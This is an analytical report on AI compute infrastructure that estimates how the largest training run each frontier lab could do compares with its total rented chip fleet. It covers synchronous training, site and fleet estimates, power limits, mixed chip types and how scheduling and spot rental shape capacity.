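# Largest training run versus total rented compute at frontier AI labs

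## What a large training run asks of its chips

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, carry out these runs on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia but also processors that Google and Amazon design. The biggest labs each have access to the equivalent of a million or more such chips. They can use considerably fewer to train one model at one time, and an estimate of the largest run a lab could perform depends on how many.

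A lab's *fleet* is all the AI chips it can use at a given moment, wherever they are and whoever owns them. A *site* is one data center campus, which may hold several buildings. A *contiguous cluster* is a set of chips on one site that share a single network fast enough for them to train one model in lockstep. A site may contain several such clusters, and a fleet usually spans several sites. Anthropic's fleet, for example, includes a campus in Indiana full of Amazon's Trainium chips, as well as Google and Nvidia chips elsewhere.

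### Why the labs rent

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, put OpenAI's capital spending at just $46 million in a quarter. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with a bill of $8.9 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab instead get a share of the enormous fleets their parent companies own.

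OpenAI presents renting as a choice. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), describes "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning", with contracts flexible enough to let the company commit money in stages as demand appears. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* relays a report by The Information that the company spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers and could not borrow on competitive terms. Both accounts can be true, since expensive borrowing would give OpenAI a reason to keep its balance sheet light.

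Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute and that it had underestimated its needs before, Global Data Center Hub reports. A lab in that position has a strong incentive to get capacity quickly from any supplier that has it. Anthropic also has reason not to depend on one supplier, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it compute while competing with it and could put their own needs first. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) draws this risk from the same prospectus. Anthropic now runs its work on four families of chips. It has also begun leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated facilities that partners run for it, which gives it more control over which chips go where, though it is still renting.

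As a result, a lab's chips arrive in batches, from several suppliers and at several sites. Good software can mostly work around this when the chips are answering customers' questions. It is harder to work around in training because of what happens within a single training step.

### One training step

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights over a long series of nearly identical steps. Commonly, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. At each step, the software splits a batch of training data among the groups. Each group runs its share through the model and measures how far the predictions were off. It then works backward through the model to compute the *gradient*, which indicates how strongly and in which direction changing each weight would affect the error. The groups then average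 their gradients, and each applies the same update to its own copy.

Engineers call this synchronous training because no group starts the next step until all have finished the current one. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe each step as a global barrier at which the copies of the model exchange gradients and make the same update, so that they stay identical.

It also means that the slowest chip determines how long each step takes. Suppose 999 groups finish their share in four seconds and one group needs five. Every step takes five seconds, and the 999 are idle for a fifth of the time. Real delays can be much longer. *ARGUS* (2026), which presents a diagnostic system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, describes a job on about 4,000 GPUs whose step time rose from about 4 seconds to more than 200 for several steps in a row. The system traced the delay to slower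 computation by chips in just two of the job's many data-sharing groups.

Slow workers, or *stragglers*, are common. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 pretraining jobs that ran at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2024. It used each job's recorded timings to simulate how long the job would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed. By that measure, 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than they could have, and the worst wasted 45% of their computing resources. Broken hardware was a minor cause. More often, the software had divided the work unevenly, so that one part of the model had more to compute than another or one group of chips received longer texts.

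Results differ on other clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues, who found components that had slowed without failing in 59% of jobs of 512 to 1,024 GPUs, with an average delay of about 35%. The causes probably vary with the quality of the hardware and how carefully its operators tune the network. We can't infer much from either set of figures about runs on 100,000 chips. Only 3.6% of the ByteDance jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more, though Lin and colleagues did not find that stragglers affected larger jobs more.

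A lab could avoid waiting for slow groups by discarding their updates or by letting each group proceed at its own speed. Lin and colleagues note that both methods change how the model learns, and that developers have mostly avoided them for fear of a less accurate model. Having spare workers duplicate the slow ones' work would add too much overhead when synchronization is this frequent. So operators try to keep groups from falling behind. ByteDance's scheduler gives each job GPUs of a single type that are as close together on the network as possible.

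That practice fits the three assumptions that Avraham and colleagues identify in ordinary large-scale training: a fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware that fails only occasionally. They work at Pluralis Research, which is trying to train models over the public internet, so they have an interest in presenting the assumptions as restrictive, but their description is fair. A good contiguous cluster satisfies all three assumptions, while a rented fleet taken as a whole may satisfy none.

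### How a model spreads over many chips

A frontier model is too large to fit in one chip's memory, so even a single copy has to be spread across many chips. Developers combine several ways of dividing the work, which differ mainly in how often the chips have to exchange results.

*Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several chips. The chips must combine their partial results after every layer, many times within a step, which is practical only over very fast links. Developers therefore usually keep it within one server or a similarly well-connected group of chips, where links such as Nvidia's NVLink carry hundreds of gigabytes per second.

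*Pipeline parallelism* gives each chip or group of chips a run of consecutive layers, like stations on an assembly line. Each chip or group passes its results to the next only after a small portion of the batch has gone through all of its layers. These results can travel between servers, over links that Avraham and colleagues put at tens of gigabytes per second. Chips sit idle whenever they have to wait for results from the previous chip or group.

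*Data parallelism*, the arrangement in the training step above, uses complete copies of the model, each working on different data. In its basic form, the copies exchange gradients once per step. Each exchange is large, since the gradients take up about as much room as the model itself, but exchanges are comparatively infrequent, and the software can carry out much of each one while computation continues.

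The technical notes *LLM training* describe a typical layout that uses tensor parallelism inside each server, pipeline parallelism across 16 servers, and data parallelism to reach a thousand servers. With eight GPUs per server, each copy of the model takes 128 GPUs, and the thousand servers hold about 60 copies. Labs adapt this layout to their hardware. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100 GPUs and added a fourth kind of parallelism, which splits long texts between chips. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, partly because the links inside its servers were slower than usual.

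Nesting the schemes lets one slow chip delay the whole run. The chips that share its layers have to wait for it, which delays their stage and then the rest of the pipeline, and every other copy of the model has to wait for that pipeline's gradients.

Beyond a certain size, training runs grow mostly through data parallelism, because a lab that obtains more chips can add more copies of the model. *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook, explains that once exchanging results takes longer than computing them, extra chips no longer bring a proportional gain in speed. The point at which this happens depends on the network. Data parallelism requires infrequent enough exchanges that the copies could conceivably be spread across buildings, or even sites.

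### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

The step above belongs to *pretraining*, the first and most tightly coupled stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. Labs then improve the model with *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, called *rollouts*, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Adjusting the weights requires the same coordination as a pretraining step. Generating the rollouts requires much less, because each copy of the model can work without exchanging anything with the other copies, as long as it receives reasonably fresh weights from time to time.

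*Inference* means running a finished model, mostly to serve customers. Each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model, and copies on different continents can serve customers without communicating. Inference therefore works well on scattered capacity. It also works well on cheaper capacity. Friar says that OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on less expensive infrastructure.

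Inference is only part of the compute used outside training, though. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that most of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Research and development includes many experiments as well as the run that produces the released model.

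### From chips to the size of a run

Chips differ in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in *H100-equivalents*, or H100e, where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion, so three of them count for about two H100s. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips counts for about two and a half. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, not memory or whether a network connects the chips, so a hundred thousand H100e spread across ten countries counts the same as a hundred thousand in one building.

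Chips calculate faster when they store each number with fewer binary digits, or bits. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 990 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit peak, but 16-bit arithmetic is more precise and has long been the standard for training. Sources do not always specify which peak they are using, and a calculation that mixes the two will be wrong by a factor of two.

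No run reaches the peak in either format. *Utilization*, or model FLOP utilization (MFU), is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose time moving data in and out of memory, exchanging results and waiting for slower chips. *How to Scale Your Model* warns that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily deliver a tenth of that if its software handles memory badly. Utilization also depends on which peak is used. A run that achieves 40% of the 16-bit peak achieves only 20% of the 8-bit peak.

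The size of a training run is the total amount of arithmetic in it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the formula is a plain multiplication:

**run size in FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds**

A cluster of 100,000 H100e has a peak 8-bit speed of 100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At 30% utilization, it performs about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) comes to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 30% figure is based on the chips doing much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic. A lab that trained entirely in 16-bit would need 60% of the 16-bit peak to match this speed, which would be very high for a run of this size.

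Three of the four inputs are fairly easy to bound. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, utilization is probably within a factor of two or so of the figure above, and a lab can hardly let one run go on for years while its competitors release new models. The number of chips is harder to bound. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100e. With the other inputs unchanged, a run on the whole fleet would use about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 17 times the worked example. But those chips came from several suppliers, and about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to inference, so it is unclear whether the formula should use the whole fleet, the largest site, one contiguous cluster, or something in between.

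## Rented fleets and their largest sites

At the end of 2025, the largest site used only by OpenAI held about a seventh of the lab's fleet. Epoch AI estimated the fleets of five frontier labs as of December 2025, each with a 90% interval, and also tracks the capacity of individual data centers over time. Each share below is the capacity of a lab's largest site that month divided by its fleet. The last column repeats the division using each end of the fleet's interval.

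| Lab | Fleet, million H100e (90% interval) | Largest site | Site, million H100e | Share of fleet | Share across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Abilene, Texas | 0.25 | 14% | 11–20% |
| OpenAI, if it had all of a shared site | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 0.37 | 21% | 17–30% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | New Albany, Ohio | 0.21 | 13% | 8–21% |
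| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | New Carlisle, Indiana | 0.47 | 40% | 27–56% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Temple, Texas | 0.17 | 17% | 10–28% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Colossus 1 or Colossus 2, Tennessee | 0.28 | 45% | 40–51% |

OpenAI has two rows because its largest site depends on who uses Fairwater Atlanta. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, OpenAI and Microsoft probably both use it, in unknown proportions. Atlanta was OpenAI's largest site if OpenAI had more than about two thirds of it. Otherwise, Abilene was. Epoch has since raised its December figure for Atlanta to 388,000 H100e, which would make the upper share 22%. In the earlier example of a 100-day run, Abilene alone would provide about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 9 × 10²⁷ for the whole fleet.

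It is unclear where the rest of OpenAI's chips were. Epoch AI links the company to two smaller sites, Microsoft's Goodyear site with about 210,000 H100e and Project Osmium with about 150,000. Even if OpenAI had been the only user of all four sites, about 760,000 H100e, or 44% of its fleet, would have been elsewhere.

Labs whose parent companies own their chips also have this gap. Google DeepMind's share is the lowest in the table. Google had at least eleven sites running by the end of 2025, ranging from about 18,000 to 210,000 H100e. Meta's share is low partly because of when it was measured. Its Prometheus site grew from about 90,000 H100e in October to 410,000 by mid-January, and the larger figure would have been about 40% of the lab's December fleet. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had the most concentrated fleet of the five, with about 90% at two sites in the Memphis area.

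### Estimating a fleet

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's fleet from the 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data center power capacity that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s. The fleet would therefore be about 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, or about 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch infers the actual mix from what Nvidia was selling as OpenAI's capacity grew, allowing for installation time, and estimates 1.74 million H100e.

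A second method supports this figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time. The biggest uncertainty is probably whether the 1.9 GW covers only computing equipment, which Epoch considers 90% likely. If it also includes cooling and other overhead, the fleet was just over a million H100e, and Abilene's share was close to a quarter.

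The estimate also leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the estimate by up to 25%. Leaving them out seems right for judging how large a training run OpenAI could do, since OpenAI probably can't reassign them to training.

Epoch's evidence for Anthropic is weaker and comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a rival look small, but Anthropic's spending suggests an even smaller fleet. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet had about three quarters as much power according to the memo. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its Amazon and Google chips. If the fleet was smaller than 1.4 GW, New Carlisle's share was higher than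 40%.

For Google DeepMind and Meta, the difficulty is how the parent company divides its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch assumes roughly 69% were up and running. It then assigns 46% of the running chips to DeepMind, with a plausible range from a third to two thirds. Epoch calls its equivalent guess for Meta "pretty rough". SpaceXAI is the easy case, because SpaceX has published chip counts for both Colossus sites. (Epoch's documentation has a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI than its announcement, 635,000 H100e instead of 615,000, which hardly changes the share.)

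### Estimating a site

AI data centers produce so much heat that most have rows of large fans outside or on the roof, which analysts can count in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the number of chips from these fans. Epoch uses the number, type and size of the cooling units to work out how much heat a site can remove, and from that estimates its *IT power*, the power that the computing equipment can draw. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. Each building at Abilene, for example, has 103 megawatts (MW) of IT power, enough for about 50,000 GB200s, or 127,000 H100e.

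Epoch checks the result against permits and company statements where it can. Backup generators usually need an air quality permit, and the application often lists the number of buildings and the capacity of each generator. Figures from six sources on Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling. If a company hasn't said which chips it installed, Epoch assumes they are the types the owner was buying at the time.

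The cooling method could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, though in the cases Epoch AI could check, the method's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. For the largest sites, Epoch expects its capacity figures to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and its opening dates to be within three months. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months.

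A site's share depends heavily on when its buildings opened, because some of these sites double within months. Amazon cools New Carlisle with outside air, so there are no large fans to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* treats four of the site's buildings as operational from December 23, 2025, because their roofs had been finished for over seven months and their generators looked complete. Without those four buildings, the site would have 300,000 H100e, and its share of Anthropic's fleet would fall from 40% to 25%. The December opening of Abilene's second building is also uncertain, because it rests mainly on an expected completion date in a state filing, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. If that building opened late, Abilene's share was only 7%.

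Some errors cancel out when Epoch's fleet and site estimates are compared. Both use much the same figures for power per chip, so an error in those figures would shift both estimates in the same direction.

Even a perfect estimate of a site's compute would give only an upper limit for a single run there. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or operator, even if no network connects them. Several customers may share a site, and a sole customer may not want to use all of it for one job. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

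### Growth since 2025

Sites have become much larger since then. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first, with 1.475 million H100e, followed by Abilene with 1.019 million and New Carlisle with 818,000. Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus had about 770,000 each. All five were larger than the largest site a year earlier.

Fleets have also grown, though there are no equally careful estimates for late 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, and Epoch AI infers from this that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and suggests roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity.

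If OpenAI's fleet has grown three- to fourfold, Abilene now holds 15–20% of it, only slightly more than its share a year ago. That estimate counts all eight of the site's buildings, but Oracle, which owns the chips there, had confirmed only six by September. Counting only those six lowers the share to 11–15%. If Anthropic's fleet has grown similarly, New Carlisle's share of it has fallen from 40% to around 20%. These figures are rough, but they don't suggest that the gap between the largest sites and the total fleets is closing.

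Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, doesn't necessarily give any one lab the largest block of chips. SpaceX owns the site and has its own AI lab, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor (a coding company that SpaceX acquired in 2026). SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026.

Epoch AI calculated from ten successive records that the largest computing capacity at one site grew 3.3-fold per year from August 2024 to mid-2026, doubling about every seven months. The rate is uncertain because there are so few data points. When Epoch randomly varied its estimates to allow for errors, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold per year. OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, which falls within that range, so we can't tell whether the largest sites are growing more slowly than the fleets or keeping up. Part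 of the growth at the largest sites comes from better chips, since the record for electrical power at one site has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

In June 2026, Epoch forecast that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 itself should keep growing, to about 1.8 million H100e in early 2027. Google's Goodnight site would then reach 2 million H100e in October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would pass 3 million around the end of that year.

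Later estimates show that some of these forecasts were too early. Abilene reached its expected size on time, if its last two buildings did open in November. Two buildings at New Carlisle slipped from June to October. The June forecast had an Amazon site in Mississippi reaching 510,000 H100e by September 2026, but Epoch now expects that in early 2028. Cedar Rapids was forecast to have almost a million H100e by mid-November 2026, but it was not among the five largest sites at the end of that month. The pause could easily last longer than Epoch expected. If labs keep adding chips during the pause, most of them will have to go to other sites.

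### Why the chips end up in different places

Electric power is probably the hardest limit on the size of a site. Microsoft built its second Fairwater site in Atlanta, about 700 miles from the first in Wisconsin, and has linked the two with dedicated fiber. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the distance to the availability of land and power, which made it "at this point necessary" to divide the work between locations. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that this lets the company draw on different power sources and avoid using up the energy available in one place. Microsoft is promoting its network between sites, so it has a reason to present the division as unavoidable.

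Still, the power figures support the claim. OpenAI's fleet needed 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Eleven months later, the largest site Epoch AI tracked had 1.25 GW of IT power, and cooling and other overhead typically add another 20–50%. The first sites with more than 1.9 GW of IT power are due in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a site could match OpenAI's 2025 fleet in H100e somewhat sooner, but by then the fleet will be several times larger.

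A region may also have enough power but no quick way to deliver it. Before a utility connects a customer of this size, it has to study whether its lines and power plants can carry the load, and it often has to build new ones. Large customers queue for these studies and the construction that follows, in some regions for years. Two 500 MW connections in different regions can therefore be ready sooner than a single 1,000 MW connection.

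At Abilene, Texas, an existing 200 MW substation could supply only the first two buildings. The other six depended on a 1 GW substation that still looked unfinished in January 2026, and the developer also built a gas power plant on the site. For Colossus 2 in Tennessee, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. At Colossus 1, also in Tennessee, a new substation was unconnected in the autumn of 2025 while workers replaced cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lowers the site's estimated capacity for those weeks from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e.

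Building a site in phases divides a fleet further. Abilene's eight buildings opened over about 13 months. A lab that is short of chips will start using each building when it opens, perhaps to serve customers, and may not want to interrupt that work when the next building is ready. A site built in phases can also end up with different kinds of chips. New Carlisle has only Trainium2 chips so far, but Epoch expects the 14 buildings due in 2028 to have Trainium3.

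When a data center site expands, the new capacity doesn't always go to the existing customer. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. The two sites could have become one very large site for OpenAI.

Using four suppliers gives OpenAI more capacity than it could get from one, but it also spreads that capacity across more places, because each supplier builds where it has land and power. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, and Microsoft owns those at Fairwater. SoftBank is the listed owner at two planned OpenAI sites in Texas and Ohio, and the Emirati company G42 is the listed owner at one in the United Arab Emirates.

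### Different chips in one fleet

Anthropic's chips would be hard to combine even if they were all in one place, because they come from three manufacturers. A GB200's peak speed is almost four times that of a Trainium2, so if each got the same amount of work in a synchronous run, the GB200 would be idle for about three quarters of every step.

A lab training one model across Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips could give the faster chips more data, but its engineers would still have to write and tune the training program separately for each kind, because they run on different software. Each manufacturer's fast links connect only its own chips, so gradients would have to travel between the groups over a slower network. The chips can also round numbers slightly differently, which makes errors in a long run harder to trace.

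A training run could still mix chip types, most naturally through data parallelism, since each copy of the model could stay on one type of chip. But this would take considerable effort, which a lab can avoid by giving each chip family its own work. ByteDance similarly uses a single GPU type per job, though on a smaller scale.

Chips from the same manufacturer can differ a lot in computing power. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 30,000 from the newer Blackwell generation. The Blackwell chips are 13% of the total but provide more than a quarter of the site's H100e. A training run that gave all 230,000 chips the same amount of work would waste most of the Blackwell chips' extra computing power.

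### Anthropic's sites

Anthropic's rented compute is divided in all of these ways. Its largest block of chips belongs to Project Rainier, Amazon's program to supply it with Trainium2 chips. In October 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic's models were running on a million of these chips in three states. That same month, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 were running in Indiana, so roughly half of Rainier was elsewhere.

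New Carlisle has since grown to an estimated 818,000 H100e. Two Amazon sites in Mississippi probably also belong to Rainier. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* puts the one in Canton at 214,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* puts the other at 171,000. Epoch considers Anthropic's use of both sites speculative. If Anthropic is the only user of both, it has about 1.2 million H100e of Trainium2 across the three sites, two thirds of it at New Carlisle.

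Most of Anthropic's Nvidia chips are at other sites. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has 276,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had been xAI's main training site, and renting a complete site is an unusually quick way to get many chips. Anthropic also rents from CoreWeave, which mainly offers Nvidia chips.

Google's chips, called TPUs, make up the third group. Anthropic rents some of them in Google's own data centers, but neither company has broken down the amounts by site. Others are at Lake Mariner, a former coal plant on Lake Ontario in New York State. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* gives the site 59,000 H100e in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records an increase to 293,000 on October 31. Epoch projects 527,000 for early 2027.

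Anthropic is developing Lake Mariner and other sites with Fluidstack, a data center company. Fluidstack (2025) announced a $50 billion deal for custom facilities in New York and Texas, with more sites to follow. One of those later sites is River Bend in Louisiana, where Lockwood expects the first hall to open in the second quarter of 2027. It will start with 245 MW, about a quarter of what New Carlisle has now.

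The five sites with individual estimates, not counting Colossus 2, total about 1.77 million H100e. If Anthropic's fleet has grown three- to fourfold since 2025, these sites make up at most half of it. The rest would be in Anthropic's part of Colossus 2, at CoreWeave, in Google's data centers and at other Amazon sites. A synchronous run at a single site could use at most the 818,000 H100e at New Carlisle, and only if Amazon's network there connects all 18 buildings and Anthropic moves every other job off them.

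## How the capacity is rented: dedicated or shared, reserved, on-demand or spot

To use a site for one large run, a lab has to control enough of the chips there at the same time and keep them until the run ends. Whether it can depends on its rental contracts. Some give the lab sole use of the chips, while others require it to share them with the supplier or other customers. Some suppliers have to wait years before taking the chips back, while others need to give only 30 seconds' notice.

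### Dedicated and shared sites

*Dedicated capacity* means chips that only one customer may use during the contract. At New Carlisle, the dedicated capacity is the whole campus, since Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user. OpenAI is likewise the only user of Abilene, whereas Fairwater Atlanta and Colossus 2 have several users.

Customers who share a site may each have a dedicated block of chips in their own buildings, or the supplier may move chips between them as demand changes, so that none can count on a fixed number. Outsiders usually can't tell which arrangement applies. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from SpaceX's prospectus that describes renting capacity at Colossus 2 to Anthropic while SpaceX trains its own model, Grok 5, there, so at least some of the site's chips are unavailable to Anthropic during that training.

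Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, and SpaceX has moved its own training to Colossus 2. Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX compute mainly for inference, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

A lab also has to divide its dedicated sites among its own teams. Researchers submit experiments of many sizes, and the lab's products need chips too, so the lab faces much the same scheduling problem as a cloud provider with many customers.

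### Why free chips may not add up to a large job

A *scheduler* is the software that decides which job runs on which chips. It can start small jobs one after another as chips become free, but a synchronous training run can't start until all its chips are available, because every step needs all of them. Engineers call this *gang scheduling*. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes its effects on two Meta clusters. If one part of a job fails, the scheduler may have to allocate the whole job again.

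*COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) gives an example of how a job can be left waiting even when enough GPUs are free. Three servers have 3, 5 and 2 free GPUs. A training job needs 8 GPUs in two groups of four, and each group has to fit inside one server to use the fast links there. Only the server with 5 free GPUs has room for a group, so the job waits while 10 GPUs sit idle. If the server with 3 free GPUs is also running a one-GPU job, the scheduler might be able to make room for the other group by moving that job to the server with 2 free GPUs.

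Large runs take whole servers, so they can't use GPUs left free on partly occupied ones. If each of a cluster's 1,000 eight-GPU servers has one free GPU, an eighth of the cluster is idle, yet a job that needs even one complete server can't start. This is called *fragmentation*. *Kant* (2025), which presents a scheduler for large AI clusters, measures it by the share of servers with some but not all of their GPUs in use.

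Zhou and Wu replayed job records from an Alibaba cluster in a simulator and examined one busy 90-minute period. With each of six existing schedulers, jobs were waiting the whole time, nearly always because the free GPUs were numerous enough but scattered across partly used servers. Over 90% of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 empty servers, but only 20 to 30 were empty, although 10–20% of the GPUs were idle. Zhou and Wu's scheduler repeatedly moves running jobs closer together, which reduced the blocked time to about 10 minutes. They picked this period to illustrate their method, so it may be a favorable case. Their test jobs also took only about eight seconds to move, and a frontier training run would take much longer.

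Real clusters also have idle chips while jobs wait. In *GFS*, Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyzed a month of records from an Alibaba cluster with 10,365 GPUs. On average, jobs held 68% of its H800 chips and 74% of its A100s. Yet the median eight-GPU task waited 4.8 hours to start, 2.7 times as long as the median one-GPU task. They partly blame a crude scheduling rule that put each task in the first place with room for it.

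*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) summarizes later research at Alibaba, which found that the main problem had become whole GPUs sitting idle on separate machines. Other idle GPUs lacked matching processors, were too far apart on the network, or belonged to users who had reserved more than they needed. Zhang and Liao also found that, in about 40 million job records, 53% of the jobs got a place on a machine but never became ready to run. Most of the records came from offline inference, and the problem was much less common among training jobs, about 92% of which did become ready.

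Google's scheduler handles large jobs much better. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) reports that jobs of every size on Google's TPUs had all their chips available at once more than 95% of the time. This is difficult because the free chips must also form the right pattern on the TPU network, and the scheduler often has to evict other jobs to make room. It mostly evicts medium-sized jobs, because restarting the largest jobs carries a high overhead and the smallest soon finish. Operators may also leave some machines partly idle so that high-priority jobs can start quickly.

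So fragmentation needn't delay the largest runs much if the operator evicts other jobs to make room. We can estimate the delay without evictions from the Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, where no job could run for more than seven days. Suppose an operator wants 1,000 servers for a large run and keeps each one empty once its current job ends. If those jobs end at an even rate over seven days, the average server is idle for three and a half days. That adds 3.5% to the chip time of a 100-day run but more than doubles that of a three-day experiment.

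Meta's scheduler could evict jobs after two hours, which shortens the wait considerably. A frontier lab can go further and clear a whole building for its final run. It then loses the experiments or customer traffic running there, which is probably a bigger loss than the idle time.

### Reserved, on-demand and spot chips

Cloud providers rent out the same chips on different terms. A *reservation* guarantees chips for a fixed period, and the customer usually pays for the whole period, even if the chips sit idle. A customer can keep *on-demand* chips for as long as it pays, but the provider doesn't promise to have any available. *Spot* chips are spare capacity that the provider rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice.

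Duan and colleagues say that spot chips typically cost 60–90% less than on-demand ones, and give 30 seconds as an example of the notice a customer gets before losing a machine. *LiveR* (2026), which presents a system for resizing training jobs while they run, puts the notice at about two minutes.

For a large run, the location of the chips matters as much as their price. In 2025, Amazon's Capacity Blocks, a kind of short-term reservation, let customers book up to 64 eight-GPU servers (512 GPUs), close together on a fast network, for up to six months. Google's flexible-start mode waited until it could supply all the chips in a request, but each rental could last only seven days. Terms like these suit experiments but are too limited for a run on 100,000 chips, so frontier labs negotiate private contracts for whole buildings or sites.

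Spot chips also tend to come in small groups. Much of the spare capacity exists because of fragmentation or because customers have reserved more than they use. *RLBoost* (2025), a system for reinforcement learning on spot chips, was designed around rented machines with two H100s because these are generally easier to get. Those machines had a single ordinary network connection, while complete eight-GPU servers had four for fast traffic between servers. A lab could rent thousands of the two-GPU machines and still not have a contiguous cluster.

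The supply of spot chips also varies over the day. In the Alibaba records, the eviction rate for spot tasks averaged about 50% over four weeks, but dropped to about 2% in quiet hours and peaked at 94% in the late morning. About two thirds of evictions happened when high-priority jobs claimed capacity reserved for them. Duan and colleagues built a scheduler that predicts demand from these jobs and cut evictions by a third.

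### Why spot chips suit synchronous training badly

Losing one machine usually stops a synchronous run, because the other machines can't complete the step without it. The more machines a run uses, the more often this happens. Suppose each eight-GPU server has a 5% chance per day of being taken back by the provider:

| Servers | GPUs | Servers lost per day | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|---|
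| 10 | 80 | 0.5 | 2 days |
| 100 | 800 | 5 | 4.8 hours |
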